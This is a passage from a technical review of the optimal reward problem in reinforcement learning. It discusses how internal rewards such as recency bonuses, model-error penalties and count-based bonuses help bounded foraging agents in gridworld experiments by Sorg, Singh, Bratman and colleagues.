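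The position of the peak also depends on which rewards the designer considers. Sorg describes a reward that is 0 for the designer's chosen action in each state and −1 for every other action. An agent with any planning depth from 1 upwards then takes the chosen actions, even if its model of the world is wrong. With such rewards in the search set, the agent at depth 1 could reach the ideal rate, a gain of 0.152. The gain would then shrink as depth increased, so the peak would be at depth 1, the lowest depth at which the agent uses its reward.

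Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, tested both kinds of reward in a version of the corridors where moves sometimes fail and eating itself earns the reward. They adjusted the rewards while the agent foraged, and averaged the results over 130 trials. Agents that used a table with a separate reward for every observation and action approached the best possible rate at every depth from 1 to 7. Agents that used a few recency features levelled off below that rate if they looked fewer than four steps ahead, but at depths 4 to 6 they reached near-optimal behaviour sooner than agents that used the table. At depth 7 neither kind of reward improved on the food-only agent.

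The table makes up for shallow planning, but the search has to find good values for all its entries. In effect, the search finds the behaviour that the agent would otherwise have to find by planning.

Full-depth planning removes the benefit of a better reward only if planning depth is the agent's only relevant limit. In another test, Sorg and colleagues gave the agent a fixed model that wrongly omitted the walls between the corridors. With the food-only reward, even a full-depth planner does badly because the model is wrong. When the researchers adjusted a table of rewards during foraging, agents of every depth eventually approached the best possible rate, although learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct model.

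*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, a later work on the optimal reward problem, assumes that every learning agent is bounded in practice, whether by computation, by how it represents the world or by its data. Better rewards may therefore exist in many settings, but a gain is not guaranteed in any particular one. For example, the forager with planning depth 8 is bounded because it cannot look 100 steps ahead, but it never needs to look that far in these corridors.

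Tests of a different limit gave mixed support for the pattern. In the 2010 paper, Sorg and colleagues also simulated a two-jointed arm that has to swing its tip above a line. It learned by Q-learning, with its joint angles and speeds divided into bins. Coarser bins let it generalise more from each experience, but with larger errors. A reward for the height of the tip helped at every resolution tested except the coarsest, where the agent's value estimates were too crude to use the information. The lack of benefit at the coarsest resolution fits the pattern for severely limited agents, but the benefit didn't disappear with finer bins. This is weak evidence against the pattern, because an agent with finer bins is still limited by its reliance on Q-learning and generalises less.

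A clear counterexample would have to come from an experiment that varies one limit at a time and keeps the search set fixed. The prediction would fail if the benefit were greatest at the most severe setting while the agent could still use its reward. It would also need revising if the benefit had two peaks, since "some intermediate level" implies only one.

All these comparisons leave out the computation needed to find the better reward. Bratman and colleagues counted it in a larger corridor world, with a 5 × 3 grid and planning depths from 3 to 11. Each corridor had a permanent food source worth 0.01, and one also had a food item worth 1, which reappeared in a different corridor each time the agent ate it. Some agents used all their computing time to plan with the designer reward. Others planned less deeply and used the remaining time to improve their internal reward as they foraged.

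With less than about 0.22 milliseconds of computing time per decision, agents that improved their reward did better over 20,000 steps than agents that planned with the designer reward. With more time than that, deeper planning with the designer reward did better, and at depth 11 it was optimal. When an agent has time to look far enough ahead, searching for a better reward therefore hurts its performance, because the search takes computing time away from planning.

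## The dark room and the fan: foragers with a faulty model of one place

Looking further ahead does not help a forager whose model makes false predictions. Sorg and colleagues studied this in two more worlds, where the forager plans with no depth limit and always sees the worm. Its model can become accurate everywhere except one place, which in both worlds lies on the short route to food. A longer route avoids that place.

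### A model in three parts

The forager observes its own location, the worm's location and whether it is hungry. The earlier foragers kept separate counts for every combination of these facts. This one has a factored model, which predicts each fact separately, using only some of the current facts. It predicts its next location from its present location and its action, ignoring the worm. It therefore needs less experience, because what it learns from a step east from a given square applies wherever the worm is. This simplification would have been harmless in the corridors with the visible worm.

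In the Dark Room world, the worm is in the top-right or bottom-right corner, and after each meal a new one appears in the other corner. A dark room of two squares occupies the centre of the grid. The forager's location sensor gives the same reading in both dark squares and works perfectly elsewhere. One move in ten fails and takes the forager in a random direction.

The factored model assumes that the current location reading and the action are enough to predict the next location. This assumption fails in the dark room, because the same exit move leads out at the top or the bottom depending on which dark square the forager is in. The forager could work out which square it is in from its history, but the model does not use history.

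The Windy world has the same unreliable movement but no dark squares. The worm is in one of two places, and a fan in the middle of the bottom row always blows away from it. When the forager is on the fan's square, the wind overrides its action with probability 0.95 and moves it in the direction the fan is blowing. Otherwise the action goes ahead, with the usual one-in-ten chance of failing.

The model goes wrong here because the forager's next location depends on where the worm is. The forager sees the worm, so nothing is hidden from it. A plain table of counts for every combination of facts would eventually model the fan correctly, but the factored model cannot, however much data it gets.

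### What the food-only forager does wrong

In the Dark Room, the food-only forager keeps going in and out of the room on the same side because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. The forager's counts include exits at both the top and the bottom, so the model assigns a fair probability to each. Stepping from one dark square to the other would help, but this leaves the location reading unchanged, so the model records it as no movement.

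This forager gets across only by accident. If a failed move is equally likely to go in any of the four directions, each step in the dark has a 1 in 40 chance of taking it to the other dark square by mistake. A forager that spends every second step in the room would need about 80 steps to cross. The measured rate was one worm every 72 steps.

In the Windy world, the food-only forager tries to push past the fan. The wind has blown it in different directions depending on which side the worm was on, but its model blends the two cases and so predicts a good chance of landing on the worm's side. The true chance is about 4.6% per try. Getting through therefore takes about 22 tries on average, each at least two steps long, while the best agent that goes round eats a worm every 12 steps.

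The food-only forager still ate about 3 times as much as a random agent in the Dark Room and 19 times as much in the Windy world. It had done far worse than a random agent in the hidden-worm world, because nothing there made it stop repeating the same behavior.

Its results also varied widely from life to life. Its average has a margin of ±0.0024 worms per step in the Dark Room and ±0.0046 in the Windy world, while every other agent's margin is below ±0.0004. If these are 95% margins, the standard deviation across lives was about 0.018 in the Dark Room, more than the average rate of 0.0138. Some foragers probably did much better than the rest because early luck gave them a model that favoured the long way round.

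### Punishing bad predictions, rewarding new actions

Sorg and colleagues added two terms to the food reward. The first, the model-error feature, measures how wrong the model has recently been about a particular move. For each possible outcome of each of its three predictions, the forager keeps a running average m, which starts at zero. Whenever it makes the move again, it updates m:

error = (1 if the outcome happened, 0 if not) − (the probability the model gave it)

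m ← m + 0.1 × (error − m)

model-error feature = (m₁² + m₂² + m₃²) / 3

The errors keep their signs until after the averaging, so the feature can distinguish a faulty model from randomness in the world. Suppose a move succeeds 92.5% of the time and the model correctly predicts this. The error is 0.075 after each success and −0.925 after each failure, so it averages zero, and the feature stays at around 0.001. Now suppose the model gives a dark-room exit a 50% chance of leading out at the top, but the forager comes out at the top every time. The error is 0.5 each time, so m climbs towards 0.5 and the feature towards 0.25/3, or 0.083. Sorg and colleagues made movement unreliable in these worlds to test whether the feature could make this distinction.

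A forager punished for bad predictions starts life with a model that is wrong almost everywhere. The model assumes that an untried action changes nothing, so the first successful step from any square is a surprise. Before its first meal, the forager could avoid all punishment by endlessly trying to eat on an empty square, an action whose result it can predict perfectly, but it would then never learn enough to find food.

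The second term, a count-based bonus, gets it started:

count-based bonus = [1/(n₁ + 1) + 1/(n₂ + 1) + 1/(n₃ + 1)] / 3

Here n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the numbers of times the forager has taken the action when the facts used by the first, second and third predictions, respectively, were the same as now. If all three counts are equal, the bonus is 1 for an untried action, 0.5 after one try and about 0.01 after a hundred. Unlike the recency bonus for the hidden worm, this bonus does not rise again when the forager neglects an action. That suits these worlds because the forager can always see the food and needs to explore only until it knows the way.

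The bonus comes from *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time* (Kolter and Ng, 2009). Their ideal agent starts with a probability for every way the world might work and plans for how its observations will change those probabilities, which is usually intractable. They proved that a much simpler agent, which plans with its average model and adds a bonus of β/(1 + n) to the reward, comes close to the ideal except on a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the world.

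They also proved that this agent, like any agent whose bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n, may never find the best policy for the particular world it is in. Their example is a choice between a gamble and a fixed payment worth slightly less on average. After a run of bad luck, the agent can stop gambling, and the bonus then fades too quickly to make it try again. A 1/√n bonus shrinks more slowly, so the agent explores much more. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) treats this bonus as the typical form and adapts the idea to reasoning by language models.

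Kolter and Ng's positive result does not apply to the forager. Their proof requires a model that can become correct with experience, and a bonus weight of at least 2 when the largest reward is 1. The forager's model stays wrong in one place, and the searches selected bonus weights less than a quarter of the weight on food.

### How much the new rewards helped

The researchers searched for the best three weights in each world, then tested the winners over 200,000 steps and averaged the results over 200 trials. They also tested each world's best reward in the other world, along with a rounded version of the two.

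| Agent | Food weight | Model-error weight | Count weight | Worms per step, Dark Room | Worms per step, Windy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random actions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Food-only reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best reward found for the Dark Room | 0.267 | −0.963 | 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best reward found for the Windy world | 0.219 | −0.975 | 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
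| Rounded reward | 0.25 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best agent that avoids the faulty place | n/a | n/a | n/a | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

With its own best reward, the forager ate more than six times as much as the food-only forager in the Dark Room and 2.4 times as much in the Windy world. It took the longer route in both worlds.

As the researchers expected, the weights are positive for food and new actions and negative for model error. The model-error weight is very large, but it multiplies a small feature. When that feature is at its limit of 0.083, the penalty for leaving the dark room is about 0.08. A forager taking the long way gets about 0.024 in food reward per step, so the penalty for each exit cancels the reward from three or four steps of foraging. Under its model, getting across should take about two exits. Ignoring discounting, the shortcut would therefore have to save about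 seven steps to be worth taking. The penalty also lasts, because the running averages change only when the forager makes the move again.

The published results do not include a forager with only one of the two new terms, so they do not show how much each contributed. The count-based bonus alone would probably not be enough. The forager might learn the long way round, but its model would still predict a quicker route through the dark room or past the fan.

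The 2010 paper labels the agent in the last row of the table "optimal", but Sorg explains in the dissertation that in the Dark Room it is only the best agent that stays out of the room. A belief-state agent would keep track of which dark square it was in and would probably walk straight through. The 0.0895 achieved with the best reward is 99% of what an agent can get by going round the room, but its distance from the true optimum is unknown because Sorg did not build a belief-state agent. In the Windy world, the agent in the last row is probably close to optimal, since pushing past the fan takes more than 40 steps on average.

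### When avoiding errors is a good idea

Other researchers have rewarded prediction errors instead of punishing them. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) traces this idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 1991 proposed a curiosity reward proportional to the model's error. Such a reward draws the agent to places where it has something to learn, but in its raw form it also keeps drawing the agent to pure noise, which no model can predict. The dark room would similarly trap a curious forager, because its errors there never go away. Whether an error should attract or repel an agent depends on whether the model can learn from it.

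Current methods that plan with learned models often penalise a different quantity, the model's uncertainty. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) gives the example of training several models and measuring how much their predictions disagree. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) points out that uncertainty is a good guide to error only if the model has enough capacity to represent the world. The factored model lacks that capacity, so several copies trained on plenty of the same forager's experience would all make the same wrong prediction about the fan. The forager's feature still detects the mistake because it compares predictions with what happened.

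*Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020) presents a closer parallel from robotics, a planner called CMAX that never corrects its model. When a move doesn't go as predicted, CMAX penalizes that move heavily and plans a way around it. It works in worlds without randomness, so one wrong prediction is reason enough to avoid a move. The foragers need a running average because even a correct model cannot predict every slip.

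CMAX is guaranteed to reach its goal only if there is always a route that avoids every move it has found to be wrongly modelled. A follow-up paper, *CMAX++* (Vemula, Bagnell and Likhachev, 2020), describes a task with no such route. A robot arm has to lift a heavy object that its model treats as light, and every plan that completes the task includes the lift. CMAX penalizes lifting so heavily that the robot's plans get worse with each repetition, and it can fail altogether. CMAX++ learns the true value of such moves by trial and error, so the planner can still use them. Both foraging worlds have a good route around the wrongly modelled place. If the dark room were the only route between the two corners, punishing the forager for entering it could make it starve.

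### Whether a good reward carries over to another world

When the rewards were swapped between worlds, the reward found in the Windy world did as well in the Dark Room as the Dark Room's own. The Dark Room reward did only 3% worse in the Windy world than the reward found there. Sorg and colleagues call this a "small and preliminary illustration" that rewards built from general features might work across different environments.

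Swapping the two rewards is a weak test because they are nearly the same. Their directions in the three-dimensional space of weights are less than 3 degrees apart. The rounded reward is an average of the two, so it tests nothing new. It is more informative that separate searches in two worlds arrived at such similar weights, but the worlds are also similar. They have the same agent, the same designer reward and the same kind of unreliable movement, and in both the model makes false predictions about location in one avoidable place. Outside foraging, the paper tested only a swinging arm, with a different reward feature, so that experiment doesn't show whether these weights carry over.

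In a later experiment, Guo, Singh and Lewis (2013), in *Reward Mapping for Transfer in Long-Lived Agents*, used a 3 × 3 maze with food in the corridors and a shelter that kept breaking down, and varied how much the designer valued each. The best weight on a bonus for visiting places the agent had not been to recently was positive when food mattered most. It was negative when the shelter mattered most, because the agent had to stay put to repair it.

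The agents in that experiment adjusted their internal rewards as they worked through a series of tasks. Starting each task with the internal reward from the previous one, rather than with the designer's reward, helped when tasks averaged 50 steps but hurt when they averaged 500. Agents did best when they learned to predict a good internal reward from the new task's designer reward. So even in one maze, no single set of weights suited every task.

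A better test of transfer would use many worlds. Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues warn in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* that a designer who tunes an agent on a simulator can accidentally fit it to that one environment. They recommend defining a range of environments, tuning on some and testing on other, newly drawn ones. For the foragers, this would mean generating grids with dark rooms and fans in different positions, searching for weights on one batch and testing them on another. Some grids should have no way around the faulty place, because a strong penalty for model error is most likely to do harm in those worlds.

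## Rewards for visiting locations, learned while the agent forages

The searches described so far tried one reward per simulated life. This is practical for two or three weights but not for many more, and it doesn't help an agent that has only one life. In 2010, Sorg and colleagues published Policy Gradient for Reward Design (PGRD), a method that adjusts an agent's reward while the agent forages.

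### What a search between lives costs

If a researcher tries ten values for each weight, two weights give 100 candidate rewards and six give a million. A reward table has a separate number for every observation and action, and the one for the visible worm had 324 entries, far too many to search this way. Each candidate also needs several lives, because the agent may get lucky in a single life. Sorg adds that such a search uses only the total score of each life and ignores everything that happened during it. It also ignores how the agent turns rewards into actions, which the designer knows from building it.

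Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, used that knowledge but still changed the reward only between lives. After each life, they calculated how every reward value had affected the agent's later choices and its final score, then moved the values in the direction that would have raised the score. In a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another, the method took over 100 lives to find a reward almost as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, and it ran in minutes rather than hours. After a life in which the agent achieved nothing, the method had no direction to follow, so they changed the reward partly at random.

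In much larger systems, researchers still often score each reward with a separate training run. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) describes searches in which a language model writes candidate rewards as computer code, and an agent has to train on each candidate for a fixed number of steps before that candidate gets a score. In *ORSO*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on each candidate for a while and then gave more time to the promising ones, which took up to eight times less computation than training on every candidate to the end. They warn that early results can mislead, because a reward that does best at first may level off later.

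### How Policy Gradient for Reward Design works

The agent is a planner, like the earlier foragers. Its reward is a weighted sum of features, R = β₁φ₁ + β₂φ₂ + …, and the planner turns that reward into actions by a fixed calculation. The weights therefore control the agent's behaviour indirectly, and we can use calculus to find how a small change in each weight affects the probability of each action. PGRD uses these results to adjust the weights so that the kinds of decision that tend to come before a meal become more likely.

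At every step, the agent first plans with its current reward, looking ahead a fixed number of steps in its model to compute a Q-value for each action. It holds the weights and its record of past visits constant during planning.

It then picks an action at random, using the softmax rule, which favours actions with higher Q-values:

μ(a) = e^(τQ(a)) / Σ_b e^(τQ(b))

Here μ(a) is the probability of action a, and τ sets how strongly the agent favours the best action. The foragers use τ = 100, so an action is 2.7 times as likely as another if its Q-value is 0.01 higher, and about 150 times as likely if it is 0.05 higher. The earlier foragers always took the best action, so a tiny change in a weight usually had no effect on behaviour and occasionally changed it abruptly, which left no slope to follow. Softmax makes the probabilities change smoothly instead.

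Next, the agent differentiates its plan. For each weight βᵢ, it calculates Dᵢ, the rate at which an action's Q-value would rise if that weight rose:

Dᵢ,d(o, a) = φᵢ(o, a) + γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) Dᵢ,d−1(o′, b*), with Dᵢ,0 = 0

Here, o is the current observation, d is the planning depth and b* is the best action at o′ according to the plan. The formula is the planning equation with feature i in place of the reward, so Dᵢ is the discounted amount of that feature the agent expects to collect if it takes action a and then follows its plan. The agent can calculate Dᵢ in the same pass as the Q-values, and the extra time and memory are proportional to the number of weights.

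The agent compares the action it took with the average over all its actions:

gᵢ = τ [ Dᵢ(a) − Σ_b μ(b) Dᵢ(b) ]

This number is positive if the chosen action led, in the plan, to more of feature i than average. A meal can depend on decisions from many steps earlier, so the agent adds gᵢ to a running total called the trace, which fades by a factor ξ at each step:

zᵢ ← ξzᵢ + gᵢ

Finally, it updates each weight with the designer reward r that it has just received:

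βᵢ ← βᵢ + α(r zᵢ − λβᵢ)

The learning rate α sets the size of the change, and λ pulls the weights towards zero to stop them growing without limit. In the foraging tests, the researchers set λ to 0 and kept the weights between −1 and 1 instead. Since r is 1 for a meal and 0 otherwise, a forager's weights in these tests change only when it eats.

Suppose a forager is equally likely to go left or right, and its plan collects 2 units of a bonus for neglected places if it goes left and 1 if it goes right. It goes left, so g = 100 × (2 − 1.5) = 50. If it eats ten steps later and ξ is 0.9, about 17 of that 50 remains in the trace. With α = 0.0007, the weight on the bonus rises by about 0.012. If the forager had gone right and eaten after the same delay, the weight would have fallen by the same amount. Over many meals these changes cancel out, unless meals follow one choice more often than the other.

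At planning depth 1, the Q-values are the rewards, so adjusting the reward directly adjusts the policy. PGRD then becomes OLPOMDP, a policy-learning method that Peter Bartlett and Jonathan Baxter published in 2000. The depth-1 foragers therefore also serve as a comparison with ordinary policy learning.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Sorg and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the weights settle at a point where the estimated slope of the designer's return balances the pull towards zero. This point is usually a local optimum, so no small change to the weights would do better, although a very different reward might.

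The slope is an estimate because the trace forgets older decisions, but the estimate is close to the true slope when ξ is close to 1. The proof also requires the model to be fixed, though it need not be correct. The learning rate has to shrink over time, but slowly enough that the weights can still change by any amount, and λ has to be greater than zero. The agent's long-run behaviour must not depend on where it started, and its record of the past must have a finite number of states.

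The foraging tests break several of these conditions. All three used a constant learning rate and λ = 0, and in two the agent was still learning its model. Sorg also notes that recency counts, which can grow without limit, violate the requirement of a finite record. So the theorem is a reason to expect the method to work, but the evidence that it works for foragers has to come from the tests.

### Why the bonus went to locations

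For the new tests, Sorg and colleagues added a feature based on where the agent has been. The location-recency feature is

φ(l) = 1 − 1/c(l)

where c(l) is the number of steps since the agent last visited location l. It is 0 for the square that the agent occupied one step ago, 0.9 for a square it last visited ten steps ago, and close to 1 for a square it has never visited. The inverse-recency feature in the original hidden-worm test used the same formula but counted the time since the agent last took a particular action in a particular state.

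Sorg says that the location version encodes a good search strategy more directly. In the corridors, nine squares and five actions make 45 combinations of place and action. Twenty are moves into walls, and six are attempts to eat on squares where no worm ever appears. A bonus for neglected actions gives the agent a reason to keep retrying all 26, but a bonus for neglected places doesn't, because an agent that walks into a wall stays on the same square, where the bonus is 0 one step later.

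Time since the last visit also helps a hungry agent find the worm. The worm must be at an end that the agent has not visited since its last meal, so the end visited longest ago is always a possible location. An agent that keeps going to that end visits the three ends in rotation, which is close to ideal.

The location bonus can affect the agent's choice only if the agent plans to depth 2 or more. At depth 1, the bonus adds the same amount to every action because it depends on where the agent is now. With deeper planning, the agent can compare the squares its actions lead to.

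Each candidate reward had four terms: the designer reward, a constant, the location-recency feature, and a similar one for the time since the agent last took each action at each location. Sorg included the last term expecting the method to learn to ignore it. Neither publication gives the foragers' learned weights or tests the two recency terms separately, so the case for locations over actions rests on the argument above, not a measured difference.

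### Correct and incorrect maps

All three foraging tests used the version of the corridors in which a planning depth of 7 is enough to foresee a meal from anywhere. (The 2010 paper numbers depths 1 to 7 as 0 to 6.) One move in ten failed and took the agent in a random direction. For each depth, the researchers tried a range of learning rates and six values of ξ, and reported the best combination. The method therefore still involved some searching between lives, but over the learning rate and ξ rather than all the weights of the reward.

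In the first test, already described with the visible worm, foragers that learned a reward did better than food-only foragers at every depth below 7. The food-only foragers learned the same kind of model from their own experience, and at depth 7 their performance levelled off after about 1,500 steps, which suggests that the model was accurate by then. A more accurate model therefore cannot explain why the foragers that learned a reward kept their advantage at shallower depths.

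The second test, averaged over 36 trials, used the fixed map that left out the walls. A forager following the food-only reward with this false map explored so badly that it learned little, so the researchers could not start the reward table at that reward. They instead started every entry at a random value within 0.001 of zero.

Foragers of every depth eventually overcame the false map, but the deeper planners took longer. The depth-1 forager learned fastest because it never used the map. A deeper planner has to learn a reward table that both corrects for the map's errors and guides its actions, and changing one entry alters the Q-values of every plan that passes through it.

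### The hidden worm again

The third test combined the hidden worm with limited planning, with results averaged over 260 trials. As in the original test, the forager's model kept predicting food at ends the forager had just emptied. Each forager started with the food-only reward and had 5,000 steps to find a better one.

Without reward learning, a depth-1 forager ate any worm it was standing on and otherwise moved at random, which yielded about one worm every 121 steps. Foragers that planned further ahead ate less, because they acted on the false predictions.

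They were not as badly stuck as the food-only forager in the original test, because a failed move sometimes carried them out of a corridor and because softmax made them less likely to return to the empty end as its predicted chance of food fell. Once that prediction has fallen to 1 in 100, a forager next to the end is only about 2.6 times as likely to step back into it as to take any other action. But they still did worse than they would have by ignoring the model.

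With the recency terms, reward learning helped at every depth. The gain was small at depth 1, as expected, because the location bonus has no influence there. It was much larger for the planners, which overtook the depth-1 forager. Planning with a false model had been a handicap but was now an advantage. The model still could not predict where the worm was, but it did capture which squares were adjacent, which was what the planners needed to reach the neglected squares that the reward now made attractive.

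Other foragers adjusted a reward table, which gave a separate reward to every combination of current observation and action but included no record of the past. At the two depths the researchers plotted, 1 and 7, these foragers did little or no better than foragers that kept the food-only reward.

This is the closest these experiments come to directly comparing rewards with and without history, but the two rewards also differed in how much they had to learn. The recency reward had four weights, while the table had dozens. A depth-1 forager eats only about 41 worms in 5,000 steps, and the weights change only at meals, so the table had little to learn from. It had room to improve even without a memory, since the best memoryless policy for this grid eats 0.0229 worms per step when moves never fail, nearly three times the rate of the depth-1 food-only forager. The table therefore did badly partly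 because it learned slowly.

But more time could not have taken the table past that limit. Failed moves don't raise the limit, because a forager whose moves never fail could make the same random moves on purpose. The researchers plotted the recency foragers' results without printing the numbers, but the plot's scale runs up to 0.08 worms per step, which suggests that the best of them ate at a rate well above the memoryless limit.

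### Why a table of rewards cannot supply a memory

Sorg and colleagues proved that a full reward table can make a planner follow any policy over its observations, even if its model is completely wrong. Choose any set of scores C(o, a), one for each observation and action, that would produce the desired action probabilities under softmax. Then set the rewards to

R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ_o′ T(o′ | o, a) max_a′ C(o′, a′)

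The subtracted term is the future value that the planner adds back when it looks ahead, so the planner's Q-values equal C exactly. This holds even if the model T is wrong, because the subtraction and the planning use the same model and the errors cancel.

For example, suppose the designer has chosen one action for each observation and gives it a score of 1 and all other actions 0. The best score is 1 at every observation, so the future value is 0.95 whatever the model predicts. The reward is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 for the chosen action and −0.95 for the others. Looking ahead adds 0.95 to each, which restores the scores of 1 and 0. The proof covers planning with no depth limit, and Sorg says it extends easily to limited depths.

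The theorem explains how the foragers with the wrong map could recover completely. With the worm in view, the best action depends only on the current observation, so the right table makes the agent behave perfectly. However, PGRD may not find that table, because it may stop at a local optimum.

It also shows that when the worm is hidden, the table cannot distinguish a forager entering a corridor from one returning from an empty end. In the middle of the corridor, the forager has the same observation both times, so with the same model the table produces the same Q-values and the same probability of turning right. The designer can choose that probability freely but cannot make it differ between the way in and the way back.

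The recency terms can, because their values change as the forager moves even when the weights stay the same. Right after the visit, the bonus for the empty end is close to zero, and it grows while the forager is elsewhere. The discussion of the original hidden-worm test covers the objection that a forager with such a record may no longer be memoryless. Sorg notes that the theorem also extends to policies that depend on the whole history, if the reward may depend on it too. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time, so no table could hold an entry for each. The location-recency feature reduces the history to nine counts, one per square.

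### Whether learning a reward repays its computation

PGRD avoids running thousands of separate lives, but it still takes computing time at every step. Bratman and colleagues asked whether that time would be better used for planning. Weak mitigation does not settle that question, because it requires only that a better internal reward exists.

Strong mitigation means that the best nested agent earns more designer reward than the best conventional agent when both have the same limit on computing time per decision. A conventional agent uses all its time to plan with the designer reward, and the designer picks the best planning settings that fit within the limit. A nested agent has to fit both planning and reward learning within the limit, so it usually plans less deeply.

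The nested agent has an inner part, the actor, which plans and acts to maximise its current internal reward, and an outer part, the critic, which chooses that internal reward and learns from the designer reward that follows. PGRD can serve as the critic if the candidate rewards vary continuously. For a finite set of candidates, Bratman and colleagues mainly used AtEase, an algorithm that tries each reward for a stretch of time before judging it. It needs these stretches because a reward's effects take time to appear and because each reward leaves the agent in a different place for the next one. If every candidate's average return settles in finite time, AtEase will with high probability come close to the return of the best reward in the set. The number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the relevant quantities.

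In the corridor test described with the visible worm, nested agents beat the conventional agent only when computing time was short. Comparing the agents at a fixed planning depth would have hidden this, because at depth 5 every nested agent beat the conventional agent over 20,000 steps but also used more computing time. All the nested agents did worse than an agent that had the best reward from the start, because they had to learn it.

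The other tests used larger problems. Most of the planners there used UCT, which samples possible futures instead of examining all of them.

| Problem | Agent's model | When reward learning did better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger corridors with pits | Correct | Below about 8 ms per decision |
| Larger corridors with pits | Learned | At every setting tested |
| Corridors with dark rooms | Fixed, with a false assumption | Below about 2 ms per decision |
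| Corridors with dark rooms | Learned, with the same assumption | At every setting tested |
| Taxi collecting passengers | Correct | Below about 4 ms per decision |
| Othello, 6 × 6 and 8 × 8 boards | Rules known, opponent's strategy not | At equal time per move |

The same false assumption misled the forager in the original Dark Room world, and reward learning could again steer the agent away from the dark rooms.

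The taxi needed different rewards at different moments, effectively a series of subgoals. A critic that used Q-learning to choose among 36 rewards in each state did well, while AtEase, which looks for a single reward for all states, did badly. The Q-learning critic also did badly once the taxi had to learn its own model. Bratman and colleagues suggest this was because the critic was learning how its rewards affected a planner that kept changing. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still describes the relationship between a reward's speed of adaptation and the learner's stability as unresolved.

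Othello is the strongest test of whether reward learning is worth the extra computing time, because it needed a lot of it there. The reward had a weight for each of the board's 64 squares, and at the most demanding settings the nested agent took nearly twice as long per move as a conventional agent with the same planning settings. It still won more often than conventional agents that used the same amount of time to plan more. But it had 30,000 games per trial to learn from, all against one fixed opponent, so the result does not show how well the learned rewards would work against other opponents.

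The conventional agents were also weaker than they could have been. When they had to learn a model, they explored only by taking a random action one time in ten. Bratman and colleagues think the nested agents did better partly because their rewards made them explore persistently and so learn their model faster. A fixed exploration bonus might have given a conventional agent some of this advantage without searching for a reward. In the small corridors, the nested agents' candidate rewards also included the distance to the food, which the conventional agents did not use. These tests show that learning a reward can be better than planning more deeply with the designer reward, but not that it is the best use of the time.

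Nobody has run this comparison on the hidden worm, where the argument for reward learning ought to be stronger. A food-only forager nearly starves there even with unlimited planning depth, so more planning time would not help it. The serious competitor would be a forager that used that time to track where the worm might be. Few beliefs about the worm's location ever arise in the small corridors, so planning with them might well take little computation. Reward learning would have a better chance in larger worlds with many more possible beliefs.

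The computation needed to find a reward also matters less if the agent can reuse what it learns. Guo and colleagues measured this in their maze with food and a shelter, where agents faced 200 tasks in a row. Some agents predicted a good internal reward for each new task, and they spent time on the prediction as well as on PGRD. Guo and colleagues varied the planning depth from 1 to 6 and the number of sampled futures from 200 to 600, then compared agents by their time per decision. For every amount of time, the best agent was one that predicted its rewards, ahead of agents that used the same time for more planning. All the agents had a perfect model of the maze from the start, so faster model learning cannot explain the result.

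## Boxes, fish and bait: foragers short of time rather than memory

A missing memory, a short planning depth or a faulty model limits a forager for its whole life. Two other experiments, both in 6 × 6 grids, used foragers without such lifelong limits. These foragers observe the full state at each step, so a memory would not help them. They learn by Q-learning, which would eventually find the best behaviour from a food-only reward, but their lives end before they finish learning.

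### Food in closed boxes

Singh and colleagues introduced the Boxes world in 2009. Barriers divide the grid into four rooms of nine squares each, with gaps between them. Boxes stand at two of the four corners, which allows six layouts. Each forager gets one layout at random and keeps it for life.

A closed box contains food. When the forager opens it, the box is half-open for one step, then fully open, and the food escapes. The forager therefore has to eat on the step right after opening the box. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step.

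The forager observes its own square, whether it is hungry, whether there is food on its square, and, from anywhere in the grid, the state of both boxes. Singh and colleagues chose the closing rule so that remembering the past would add nothing to these observations. If a box tended to close after a certain time, a forager that remembered when it had opened the box could predict when it would close.

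The researchers tried about 54,000 reward functions. Each assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and box states, regardless of the forager's location. They tested each reward function with the learning rate and exploration rate that worked best for it, and averaged the results over 200 sampled worlds.

They ran the search under two conditions. In the constant condition, the forager lives for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contain food. In the step condition, it lives for 20,000 steps and there is no food for the first 10,000. The observation in the step condition leaves out how much time has passed, so it is not quite the full state. But the forager could not use memory to anticipate the change, because nothing in the first half of its life predicts it.

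The table lists the winning rewards. A food-only reward here has one value when the agent has just eaten and another when it is hungry, regardless of the state of the boxes.

| Situation | Constant: best reward | Constant: best food-only | Step: best reward | Step: best food-only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just eaten, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
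| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the best reward gives 0.1 or 0.2 for opening a box, whether or not the forager then eats. The best reward in the step condition also favors opening, giving −0.05 for an ordinary hungry step but −0.01 for a hungry step with a box half-open. Without the 0.05 penalty common to every situation, it would give 0.04 for opening a box, 0.35 or 0.55 for a meal, and nothing otherwise.

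### Why opening boxes becomes rewarding

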